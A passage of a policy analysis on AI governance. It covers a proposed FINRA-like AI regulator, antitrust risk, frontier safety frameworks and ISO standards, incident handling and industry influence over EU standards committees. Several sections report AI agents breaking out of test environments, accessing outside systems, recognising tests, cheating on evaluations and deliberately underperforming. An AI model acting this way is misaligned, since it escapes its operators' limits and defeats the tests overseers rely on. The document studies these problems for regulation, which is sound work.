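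The body would face national security problems that FINRA never had to solve. A test of a frontier model might reveal a new way to attack a power grid, whereas no FINRA examination has produced a finding with security value of its own. The body would also have early access to every leading developer's models, making it a prime target for spies. Working too closely with the intelligence agencies could turn it into an arm of them, but keeping too far away might leave dangerous abilities unexamined. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose setting three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details.

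The body would also need legitimacy outside the industry and outside the United States. Allied governments would be reluctant to let an American body funded by American companies judge international standards. The public might not trust it either if it tested for cyberattacks and weapons but ignored jobs and privacy. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups. Thomas would make foreign developers follow the rules without giving them a vote or a board seat, partly because their staff could not get US security clearances. The clearance problem is a practical one, but excluding foreign developers would make the body harder for other countries to accept.

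Access and talent are harder to secure than board seats. Developers currently grant access to their models one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. Nguyen and colleagues want multiyear agreements that tie a company's money to access, including access to models it uses only internally, so that the company cannot quietly withdraw either the money or the access. Good testers are also expensive. Thomas estimates that a strong AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, so the entire annual budget of the US government's testing centre would pay for about ten.

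The last problem is that tests of frontier models are still unreliable, so Nguyen and colleagues want the body to say openly that its early results are provisional. This could disappoint politicians and customers who hope for a simple certification that a model is safe.

The plan would address conflicts of interest mainly by separating funding for writing standards from funding for testing tools. Only neutral funders from outside the industry would pay to define "safe" and "tested". Developers would fund shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, so that different testers' results are comparable. Public interest organisations would run the tests. One possible pair is RAND, which has decades of experience with classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil and political rights.

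Neutral funding would stop a developer from threatening the budget of the people writing a rule it disliked, but Nguyen and colleagues do not identify a source for the money. If it came from the government, political influence could replace commercial influence. The separation between the companies and the standards would also be incomplete, because a standard can usefully require only what somebody can measure, and the companies would pay for the measuring tools. The arrangement would still be an improvement on the Standards Authority, where the developers are creating the body that will write the standards.

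Thomas prefers a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. No single developer could then cut off the body's funding, and users of foreign models on American computers would also contribute. This seems the more practical option, but it needs an Act of Congress.

Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, questions whether a government supervisor is worth having. He argues that the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the president, so any AI regulator would be too. He would rather copy the system used in accounting, where independent boards write the standards and outside auditors check each company. Thomas agrees about the president's control but thinks a private board could provide the independence a government supervisor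 would lack, as long as the president could not remove its members.

The history of accounting supports Gadinis only partly. The international accounting committee started in 1973 as what he calls a "club". It separated from the industry that funded it only in 2001, under pressure from the SEC, the US securities regulator, which refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. The Standards Authority would also start as a club, but no regulator has yet made a similar demand of it.

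### Public power in private hands

A body with FINRA's powers could decide whether a company may sell a model worth billions of dollars. The US Constitution limits how far Congress can give such power to a private organisation. The Cato Institute explains that courts have allowed private bodies to help regulate an industry when public officials keep the final authority. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage of the case that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

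The usual reply is to give the supervisor more control. Under Thomas's design, a government agency would approve every rule and hear appeals. It could also enforce the rules itself, and write its own rule if the private body missed a deadline. The Cato Institute accepts that this helps in court, but points out that it brings back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. It says the securities industry has already largely shifted from self-regulation to federal administration.

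The institute would instead create several smaller bodies, each under an agency with expertise in its subject. A body for cybersecurity might answer to CISA, and one for biological risks to the health department. Private experts would write and run the tests, while the government would make or promptly review any decision to block a model. This deals well with the legal problem. But one general-purpose model might have to satisfy several bodies, and an AI agent that ignores its instructions does not clearly fall under any of them.

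A broader objection would rule out FINRA as well. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA's officials exercise executive power, so the Constitution requires the president or another proper authority to appoint them. Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, made this argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. An advocacy group's brief is much weaker evidence than a ruling, but it shows that an AI regulator modeled on FINRA would face the same legal challenges.

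Both objections are much weaker against the Standards Authority as reported, because a voluntary association has no government power to misuse. But the companies also gave up the most obvious protection against antitrust claims when they gave up a federal supervisor.

### Antitrust and the September lawsuit

Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, and *Governing AI Without Agencies* calls it the central legal limit on this kind of private governance. An example came on 18 September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, as the Associated Press reported that month in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

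The suit is about a slowdown, not common standards. But the Standards Authority could face a similar claim if it required members to hold back a model until it passed a shared test, because that rule would also delay products. A standard that covers how to test a model and leaves the release date to each company seems legally safer, though it would do less to help a company that wants to slow down but fears that its rivals will not.

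Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work did not have to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. *Governing AI Without Agencies* recommends transparent procedures, fair treatment of members and strict limits on the information they share. These precautions would probably reduce the antitrust risk but not remove it.

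Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for safety coordination. Until then, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. This could happen quickly, but it would require the White House support that the Treasury's plan failed to get.

### Costs for smaller companies

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a related complaint, accusing the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He thinks the dispute is over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez runs a smaller rival, so he has an interest in saying this, but the economic argument does not depend on his motives.

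Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If testing and paperwork cost $10 million for each model, a company that spends $1 billion on a model would pay an extra 1%, while one that spends $50 million would pay an extra 20%. The large company might even welcome the rule if it kept the smaller one out of the market.

Thomas replies that the costs of taking part are tiny compared with the cost of computing for a frontier model. He would apply the rules only to developers whose models took at least 10²⁶ basic arithmetic operations to train, a threshold that only a handful of models on the market had reached by July 2026. The small company in the example would then probably be exempt. Start-ups above the threshold would get a vote on the rules. The government would set the threshold, because established companies could otherwise change it to suit themselves.

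This answers the objection fairly well for companies that train frontier models, but is less convincing for companies that only use them. Under the same design, American firms that deploy a foreign open-weight model would bear the cost of compliance but have no part in the private body. A public register of models already tested at the government's expense would reduce that cost. The Standards Authority has not published a threshold, so outsiders cannot yet tell which companies its standards would burden.

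### What FINRA's own record supports

FINRA's best-documented failure occurred under its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. In 1996 the SEC found that the association had not properly overseen the Nasdaq stock market and that firms trading on Nasdaq had gained undue influence over how the association regulated them. The SEC imposed 14 undertakings, including requirements for public representation in the association's governance (Bureaucracy Times, *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules*, 2026). The SEC's findings are evidence that an industry can capture its own regulator even under federal oversight.

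The evidence from recent years is less solid but also points towards leniency. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who said its fines were too low and some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. When FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 firms qualified. The consultancy works for lawyers in securities disputes, so it may have read the criteria broadly, but zero is still surprisingly low for a new power.

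FINRA also considered changes in 2026 that might benefit its members. PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, said proposed arbitration rules would make it harder for investors to get justice. According to Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*, FINRA seemed open to enforcement recommendations that could give firms more transparency and more chances to defend themselves. The enforcement changes could simply make the process fairer, since the *Alpine* case suggests that FINRA can be too quick to punish as well as too slow.

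This evidence suggests that a self-regulator needs somebody outside the industry who can investigate it and order changes. It cannot show that self-regulation is worse than the alternatives, because none of it measures how much misconduct FINRA prevents or whether a government agency would have done better with the same firms.

FINRA is trying to undo part of the 1996 settlement. Its board has 22 to 25 members, with ten seats for the industry, one for the chief executive and the rest for the public. On 2 November 2026 it asked the SEC to approve a smaller board on which industry members would outnumber public members by one or two. FINRA argues that the old conflict ended when the association sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that independent hearings, internal audits and the SEC would still protect the public. The audit committee would keep its public majority.

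FINRA's argument about Nasdaq is reasonable, but FINRA is still funded by the member firms it disciplines. Thomas treats a majority of independent members as a primary defence against capture in his design for AI, so his model is moving away from one of the features he most wants to copy. FINRA at least has to make its request in public and persuade the SEC, whereas the Standards Authority, under the plan reported in September, could change its board without outside approval.

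## What the documents ask a developer to do

The planned Standards Authority has not yet published a standard, but its drafters could borrow from many existing texts. Most of these call for a developer to follow a process but let the developer decide how good the result must be. A few specify how to measure something. Hardly any set a result that a frontier model must achieve, and the clearest exceptions are limits that companies chose for themselves.

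### Process, measurement and threshold

A process requirement obliges a developer to carry out an activity, such as assessing risks before a release. An auditor can check this from minutes and reports without running the model. A measurement requirement also specifies the method, such as which tasks to use, how many attempts to allow and how to score them, so that two engineers who follow it separately should get similar figures. A threshold requirement sets which figures are acceptable.

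Suppose a standard addressed AI agents that exceed the limits their operators set. "Assess whether the agent might exceed its limits" would be a process requirement. "Run the agent 1,000 times on these tasks in a sealed network and count the runs in which it tries to get out" would require a measurement. Adding "and stop if the count is above zero" would set a threshold.

Documents often mix the levels. The guidance on automated tests from the institutes' international network is mostly about measurement. MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark has thresholds, but for harmful answers rather than dangerous abilities. The EU's code of practice requires a developer to have a threshold without specifying where it should be. That is stricter than a process requirement alone, but two companies can comply with very different limits.

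### Company frameworks and risk management standards

In October 2025, Ziosi and colleagues, a group of 23 authors led from Oxford, compared the two main families of documents. They chose the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta because these were among the most established. They compared them with ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. They also drew on ISO/IEC Guide 51, on safety in standards, and ISO 14971, on medical devices. They left out ISO/IEC 42001 because risk management is only one part of it.

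The comparison follows the usual steps of risk management.

| Step | Risk management standards | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Top management answers for risk and provides resources; a separate body oversees it | A named person or committee is responsible; most say little about resources |
| Risk criteria | Decide how to define and measure likelihood and consequences | Capability thresholds, mostly in words and with little justification |
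| Identification | Search widely for sources of risk, possible events and gaps in knowledge | Mostly a list fixed in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Analysis | Use several techniques to estimate likelihood and severity | Mainly tests of the model, with early warning signs that trigger deeper tests |
| Evaluation | Compare the results with the criteria and document the decision | Compare abilities with thresholds, then decide on safeguards or release |
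| Treatment | Justify safeguards, plan them, check them and judge the remaining risk | Safeguards specific to AI, such as misuse filters and staged release, with few details on how to apply them |

The most serious gap in the company frameworks is that they seldom explain how to get from a test result to an estimate of risk. A capability threshold describes what a model could help somebody do. A developer also has to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Without those estimates, it is unclear whether a "high" level for cyberattacks is as dangerous as a "high" level for biological weapons, even within one company.

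The standards call for those estimates, but the general ones don't explain how to produce them for a language model. More specialised standards describe techniques such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Few people have tried these techniques on frontier AI. The standards also differ in how they define risk. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which could include a threat to a company's profits, whereas ISO 14971, the medical device standard, defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The medical definition seems the better starting point for safety.

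Company frameworks go further than the general standards on some practical points. Meta's framework links its risk thresholds to three options: stopping development, withholding release, or releasing. Some frameworks have procedures for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that future standards should combine the structure of the older documents with the specific measures in the newer ones.

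This is sensible, though several of the authors work on standards and may be inclined to see their value. The comparison also covers only what companies publish. A developer may have good reasons for a threshold without publishing them, so the study is better evidence of what an outsider could check than of how carefully the companies work.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a separate assessment of twelve companies' frameworks, was harsher. It found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. The median framework scored about 18%. The assessment acknowledges that low scores may be natural in a young field that lacks the decades of practice other industries have, but a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%.

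### An agent that acts outside its test

Suppose a developer is testing an agent on a cybersecurity task, and the agent starts acting on an outside firm's computer system without being told to and without the firm's consent. Staff notice and stop the run. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted real cases in which agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

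ISO/IEC 42001 would have required the developer to assess its risks and choose controls before the test. The standard lists possible controls in an annex, and the developer must justify leaving any of them out. ISO/IEC 23894 offers advice on the same assessment but contains no requirements. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework suggests that somebody should have the means and the responsibility to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These documents are useful, but none of them settles whether the agent should have had internet access.

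The practices on agent incidents that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 are much more specific. They recommend giving an agent only the access it needs, limiting its network connections to an approved list where possible, and sending any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. The developer should give the agent clear written limits, expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in the controls, and test the controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them.

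An engineer could build most of this from the text, and an auditor could inspect it. The practices still belong at the process level because they don't specify how to measure whether the controls work well enough. The agencies ask each developer to create its own severity scores for incidents, and they list a common scoring system as future work.

The EU's code of practice requires more measurement. Every signatory to its safety chapter must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must use state-of-the-art tests and define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The code does not name the tests or set the levels. An incident like this one would be important evidence in the assessment because it shows what an agent did outside its limits.

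Among company documents, OpenAI's 2025 framework has explicit thresholds. A model reaches the "high" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI then requires strong safeguards before release. The framework also requires safeguards during development, when this incident happened, but only at the higher "critical" level. The thresholds are based on what a model can do, so a moderately capable agent that often ignored its instructions could stay below them.

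OpenAI has since addressed the development stage more directly. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Its guidelines include a section on investigating incidents. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sandboxed environments for research, close monitoring of models in internal use, and incident response and disclosure.

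Once staff have stopped the agent, ISO/IEC 42001 requires the developer to deal with the consequences of any failure to meet its own requirements, look for the cause, check that the correction worked and keep records. But the standard's control on event logs calls for them, at a minimum, only while a system is in use, so the developer decides whether to keep them during testing. A certified company might therefore have a report on the incident but no log of what the agent did. The October practices treat collecting, retaining and analysing evidence as a separate task.

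The documents differ most on whom to tell. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a government body, from information sharing, which is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on planning how to inform a system's users about incidents, but the outside firm in the example is not a user. NIST's framework covers the firm better because it suggests that organisations communicate incidents to affected communities. The October practices cover the firm, the government and the public separately.

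Of these documents, only the EU's Code sets deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that California's Senate Bill 53 also varies its deadlines with severity, while New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. If the agent in the example did no serious damage, the Code might not require a report.

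The October practices would probably still apply, because their definition of an incident does not require an effect on an outsider. They also cover near misses, such as an attempt that a gateway blocked. But the definition excludes actions that an attacker caused by planting instructions for the agent. Such actions might do the same damage to the outside firm, so a developer would also need its ordinary cybersecurity procedures.

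The remaining documents add little detail for this case. AISI's October list consists of proposals, and the controls AISI added after its own incident in August are closer to what this developer would need. The Joint Commitment, as Duball and Open Magazine describe it, relies on general controls and audits.

The table summarises what each document would mean for this incident. "Own" indicates that the developer chooses the method or limit.

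| Document | Do | Record | Measure | Report | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assess risk, choose controls, correct the cause | Assessment, decisions and corrections | Own methods | Users, under the developer's plan | Process |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Follow advice on assessing and treating risk | The process and its results | Own criteria for likelihood and consequences | People with an interest in the decision | Process, advice only |
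| NIST's framework | Arrange for shutdown and recovery | Incidents and risks it cannot measure | Own metrics | Affected people and organisations | Process, advice only |
| EU Code of Practice | Assess loss of control and apply safeguards | Tests, risk levels and the incident's causes | State-of-the-art tests, own choice | EU and national authorities, within 2 to 15 days if serious | Process and partly measurement; own threshold |
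| OpenAI's framework and guidelines | Apply safeguards and investigate | Safety documentation for training runs | Abilities against its thresholds | Internal reviewers; some public disclosure | Process and own threshold |
| US incident practices | Restrict access, monitor, shut down, strengthen controls | Evidence about the incident | Own severity score | Affected parties, government and public | Process, with specific controls |
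| AISI's October list | Help develop urgent practices | Nothing mandatory | Nothing mandatory | Nothing mandatory | Proposals for later norms |
| Joint Commitment | Maintain controls and accept audits | Own records for auditors | Monitor abilities, own methods | The board's committee | Process |

None of these documents limits how often an agent may act outside its instructions. The only fixed numbers in the table are the Code's deadlines for companies to report harm. The newest texts fit the example best, partly because they could draw on recent incidents. ISO/IEC 42001 still has one advantage, which is that its rule on correcting failures applies equally to unforeseen kinds of incident.

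### Why thresholds are rare

Other industries do set numerical limits. Ziosi and colleagues report that aviation accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours, so engineers can't verify the limit by flying. Instead, they estimate how often each part fails and how failures combine. A neural network has no comparable list of parts with known failure rates, so evaluators have to rely much more on testing the whole system.

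Testing alone gives weak assurance about rare events. If an agent completes 1,000 independent runs without exceeding its limits, the true rate of violations could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A rough way to calculate this bound is to divide three by the number of clean runs. At that rate, a company running 100,000 similar sessions a day could have 300 incidents daily. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million clean runs. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere.

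That assumption is doubtful. In an April 2026 experiment, AISI put an agent in a sandbox, and despite countermeasures the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. An agent that can recognise a test might behave differently during it. AISI also found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities. A model that finds a shortcut can score well without having the skill the test was meant to measure. Models can also hide a skill by deliberately underperforming.

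Test results also depend on the conditions of the test. AISI showed that raising an agent's computing limit changed its measured capability and even how fast frontier capabilities appeared to advance. A threshold would therefore have to specify the computing limit along with the tasks, tools and scoring. Readers may not be able to tell what choices a company made about these from a single percentage in its report. Ziosi and colleagues found that frameworks rarely explain how uncertainty affects their thresholds, although companies may consider it internally.

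Even a well-specified test may become less useful as models improve. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models get nearly everything right. It can then no longer distinguish between them, or rule out abilities beyond its hardest task. James Gealy, who edits SC 42's document on benchmarking and red teaming, discussed saturation in an interview with Z/Yen. The problem is already developing in AISI's simulated cyberattacks, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the multi-step simulations from start to finish.

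The abilities a threshold has to cover also change quickly. AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every five months. At that rate, it would grow almost 150-fold in three years, the usual life of a management-system certificate. The trend is not a reliable guide over that long a period, but ISO's usual five-year review cycle is too slow for a fixed threshold of this kind.

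A developer can also change what its product can do without retraining the model, by adding tools or increasing its computing budget. A certificate would have to apply to the complete product, not just the model, to cover these changes, but it might then have to lapse after almost every update.

A threshold can still be useful as a trigger for action, even if staying under it doesn't prove that a system is safe. For instance, a standard could require a developer to pause and investigate if its agent left the test environment even once. The standard would also have to set the number and difficulty of the test runs, because otherwise a developer could avoid triggering the rule by running fewer or easier tests. AISI's simulations already provide part of what such a rule would need. In them, GPT-6 Astra took a certain kind of unsanctioned action more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. Regulators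 would still have to decide how much of this behaviour to accept, which is partly a political question.

### Should certification start with processes?

The argument for certifying processes first is based on these weaknesses in measurement. Auditors can already check whether a company assesses risks, keeps records and gives somebody the power to stop a release, and these arrangements usually outlast any one model. ISO/IEC 42001 allows for changes to the product by requiring a new risk assessment when they are significant. Process requirements can also produce logs and reports that standards writers might later use to set thresholds. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recommended this order for much the same reasons.

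A company can follow a sound process and still approve an unsafe model. Its staff may choose tests that are too easy, or misjudge a risk nobody has seen before. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. An auditor can object if the criteria are missing or if staff ignore them, but has little basis for objecting that they are too lax. Customers may still read the certificate as a judgement about the model.

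Safety cases, which OpenAI's September guidelines treat as a long-term goal, would partly close this gap. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Before testing the agent in the example, the developer would have to argue that its controls would keep the agent away from outside systems, and explain what would happen if those controls failed. A reviewer could reject the argument even if staff had followed every procedure. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power.

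A persuasive safety case can be wrong too, especially if the company that wrote it also decides whether to accept it. The stronger version of the process-first approach would therefore give outside evaluators the evidence behind each decision, including failed tests and the conditions under which staff ran them. The October practices move toward this by recommending that developers work with independent auditors and evaluators. Until thresholds are available, a certificate should state plainly that the auditor assessed how the company makes decisions, not whether its models are safe.

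## Who has a vote, who pays and who can steer the result

How often an AI agent may break its instructions is partly a political decision. Political scientists identify three reasons for accepting a rule that other people wrote. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from giving the people affected a say, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problem. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how open and fair the procedure is.

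Whether a body gives people a vote is a separate question from whether it makes AI safer. AISI's tests have led developers to repair faults, although the public has no vote on its advice. SC 42 gives every participating country a vote, but nobody has yet shown that its standards make AI systems safer. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the EU's AI Act, describes a dilemma for CEN and CENELEC, which have to settle questions of value that lawmakers left open. They arguably lack the legitimacy to answer these questions themselves, but if they wait for people with opposing interests to agree, they may wait forever.

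Capture can undermine all three kinds of legitimacy. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation that favours them, because a few firms with a lot at stake organise more easily than a large public whose members each lose a little. For example, a company that sells recruitment software across Europe can pay somebody to follow a draft standard for three years, but a job applicant whom the software might wrongly reject can't.

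A company or government can steer a body by supplying its drafters, funding it, controlling its access to models, hiring its staff or choosing its leaders. The European committee on AI, JTC 21, is the best-documented example of steering by supplying drafters.

### Who sits on JTC 21

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people, mainly through LinkedIn. It searched for profiles that mentioned the committee, then added people whom others had named in posts and a few from conference biographies.

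| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55% of the count, giving industry a majority. Among the largest technology companies, Microsoft, IBM, Huawei, Amazon and Google together had only about 15 current employees in the count, roughly a tenth of the total. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies.

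The count is also incomplete. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, so the researchers missed over a quarter of them. The method may also overstate the share of consultants, because consultants can win clients by advertising their committee work online, while civil servants gain little from doing so. The researchers, however, saw no reason to think that some groups were more likely than others to mention the committee online.

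At that point the European Commission accepted that industry held the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical work. About a year later, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, it cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. The results are on a members-only platform, and the Commission did not give the response rate.

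The two counts may not conflict as much as they seem to. Without the consultants, corporations had only 38% of the people Corporate Europe Observatory found. A self-employed consultant could reasonably tick "independent" on a questionnaire, and if most did, the same members would be counted as mostly non-corporate. The disagreement is therefore largely about whom the consultants work for, which they do not have to declare. The committee's membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

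CEN and CENELEC's own statement to the Ombudsman dealt with transparency rules and gave no breakdown. They said they had done more than usual to inform the public, citing a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Smith, who has inside knowledge of the committee, calls it the largest and most inclusive that anyone in the standards community has seen. That could be true even if industry has a majority, since standards committees have historically had very few members from civil society.

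National bodies hold the votes, so their committees matter at least as much. Companies made up 56% of the French committee, 50% of the British one and 58% of the Dutch one (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. Membership figures can also overstate how many people take an active part. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

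A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One expert said that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions, and that they all turned out to have the same line manager. That expert was anonymous, but a former representative of the European consumer organisation BEUC described similar behaviour under her own name, and Roberts and Ziosi heard the same complaint about ISO. Microsoft employees also regularly led at least three national delegations. They had to present their national committee's agreed position, though delegates have some freedom in how firmly they defend it.

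### An attempt to steer a text

The dispute over quality management is better evidence than head counts because it shows what happened to a standard, not just who could influence it. An expert who sits on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American companies had pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard at SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject. If JTC 21 had agreed, companies that already followed ISO/IEC 42001 would have had little left to do.

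The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for the Act, partly because it defines risk in terms of the organisation. The same expert said that this definition could have let a company weigh harm to human rights against its own profits. JTC 21 went through the text line by line, kept what fitted the Act and wrote a separate standard, EN 18286.

The companies did not get the text they wanted, and the main reason seems to be that a public authority could refuse to cite it. But Corporate Europe Observatory says the dispute delayed the start of work by more than a year. That would explain most of the 17 months between the Commission's request and the committee's approval of the project. Some interviewees suspected, without offering proof, that the companies wanted the delay. But a company with customers on several continents has a legitimate reason to prefer one standard for all of them.

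People who influence an ISO text can also influence European standards, even when JTC 21 writes its own version. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO and IEC documents. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify an editor for seven international standards, and six of those had an editor from a company.

Appointing independent experts to chair the drafting, as the Commission did for its code of practice on general-purpose models, does not remove the problem. Model developers had workshops with those experts that other participants could not attend. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) covers a later report in which the same campaigners said that large technology companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the text. The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object to the code.

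### Money, models, staff and leaders

The Frontier Model Forum is the body most vulnerable to pressure from its funders, because it depends on fees from the six companies whose practices it writes about. If they pay equal shares, losing one member would cost it a sixth of its income, so even a mild threat to leave could influence it. There is no public evidence that a member has made such a threat. A national standards body has many more members and also earns money from sales, so it could lose one technology company with little difficulty.

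The clearest risk for AISI is that others control its access to models. It lost early access for 17 days after the White House intervened. This is stronger evidence of risk than dependence on fees, because someone used the power to withhold access. The interruption affected what AISI could test, but there is no sign that AISI changed a recommendation to get its access back.

AISI is probably also the most exposed to industry influence through hiring, since it has recruited senior people from companies whose models it tests. Staff who hope to return to a developer, where pay is much higher, have a reason not to make enemies there. Nobody has documented AISI softening a finding for this reason. An institute that refused to hire such people would be more independent but know less about the models. Standards committees have similar ties to industry. Corporate Europe Observatory found six former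 long-time IBM employees on JTC 21, and a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft ran one of SC 42's working groups.

The American centre, CAISI, is the most open to influence through its leadership, as the firing of one director within days showed. Industry has a weaker form of this influence at SC 42. At the start of 2025, an executive from Huawei's research arm chaired the committee, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia ran some of its working groups. The person who runs a group judges when it has reached consensus, which is a real advantage. But the group's text still has to pass a vote of the participating countries, whereas nobody outside the US government votes on CAISI's guidance.

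### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

After its count, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission in May 2025 for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. The Commission replied in August that it did not hold these documents. By then Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025.

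The complaint relied on *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. The campaigners argued that the Commission must therefore ensure that people can see who writes them. They wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, with public affiliations, minutes and working documents. Consultants would have to name their clients.

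In its reply of February 2026, the Commission made three main objections. It said that drafts and minutes are not law, because a standard has legal effect only after the Commission cites it. It also said that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would shut out companies that make AI systems, whose expertise the committee needs. The Commission also described its own checks. Seven of its officials were registered as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft for the AI Act and found problems with the level of detail, structure and scope.

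The last objection is a good reason not to copy the expert-group rules in full, but it does not apply to naming an expert's employer. Commercial harm is a better reason to withhold a draft that CEN and CENELEC will later sell than to withhold a list of names. The Commission had earlier also cited data protection as a reason to withhold the list, though many of the experts advertise their membership themselves.

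The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the Court had not yet decided whether the public interest also required disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked her staff to find out whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

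On 25 November 2026, Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission held the standards bodies to account, reviewed the substance of their work and was trying to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, the Ombudsman put this request in the headline of *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

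Both sides can therefore claim some success. The Commission broke no rule of good administration, but the committee's membership is still secret. The Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, and she has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. A new law could go further. By early October 2026 the Commission had proposed replacing the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation with one that adds requirements on transparency and inclusivity, according to Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal.

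### Paying to read the law

Most standards bodies sell their standards, and the income helps pay for writing new ones. This is awkward when a standard has legal force, because people have to pay to find out what the law requires.

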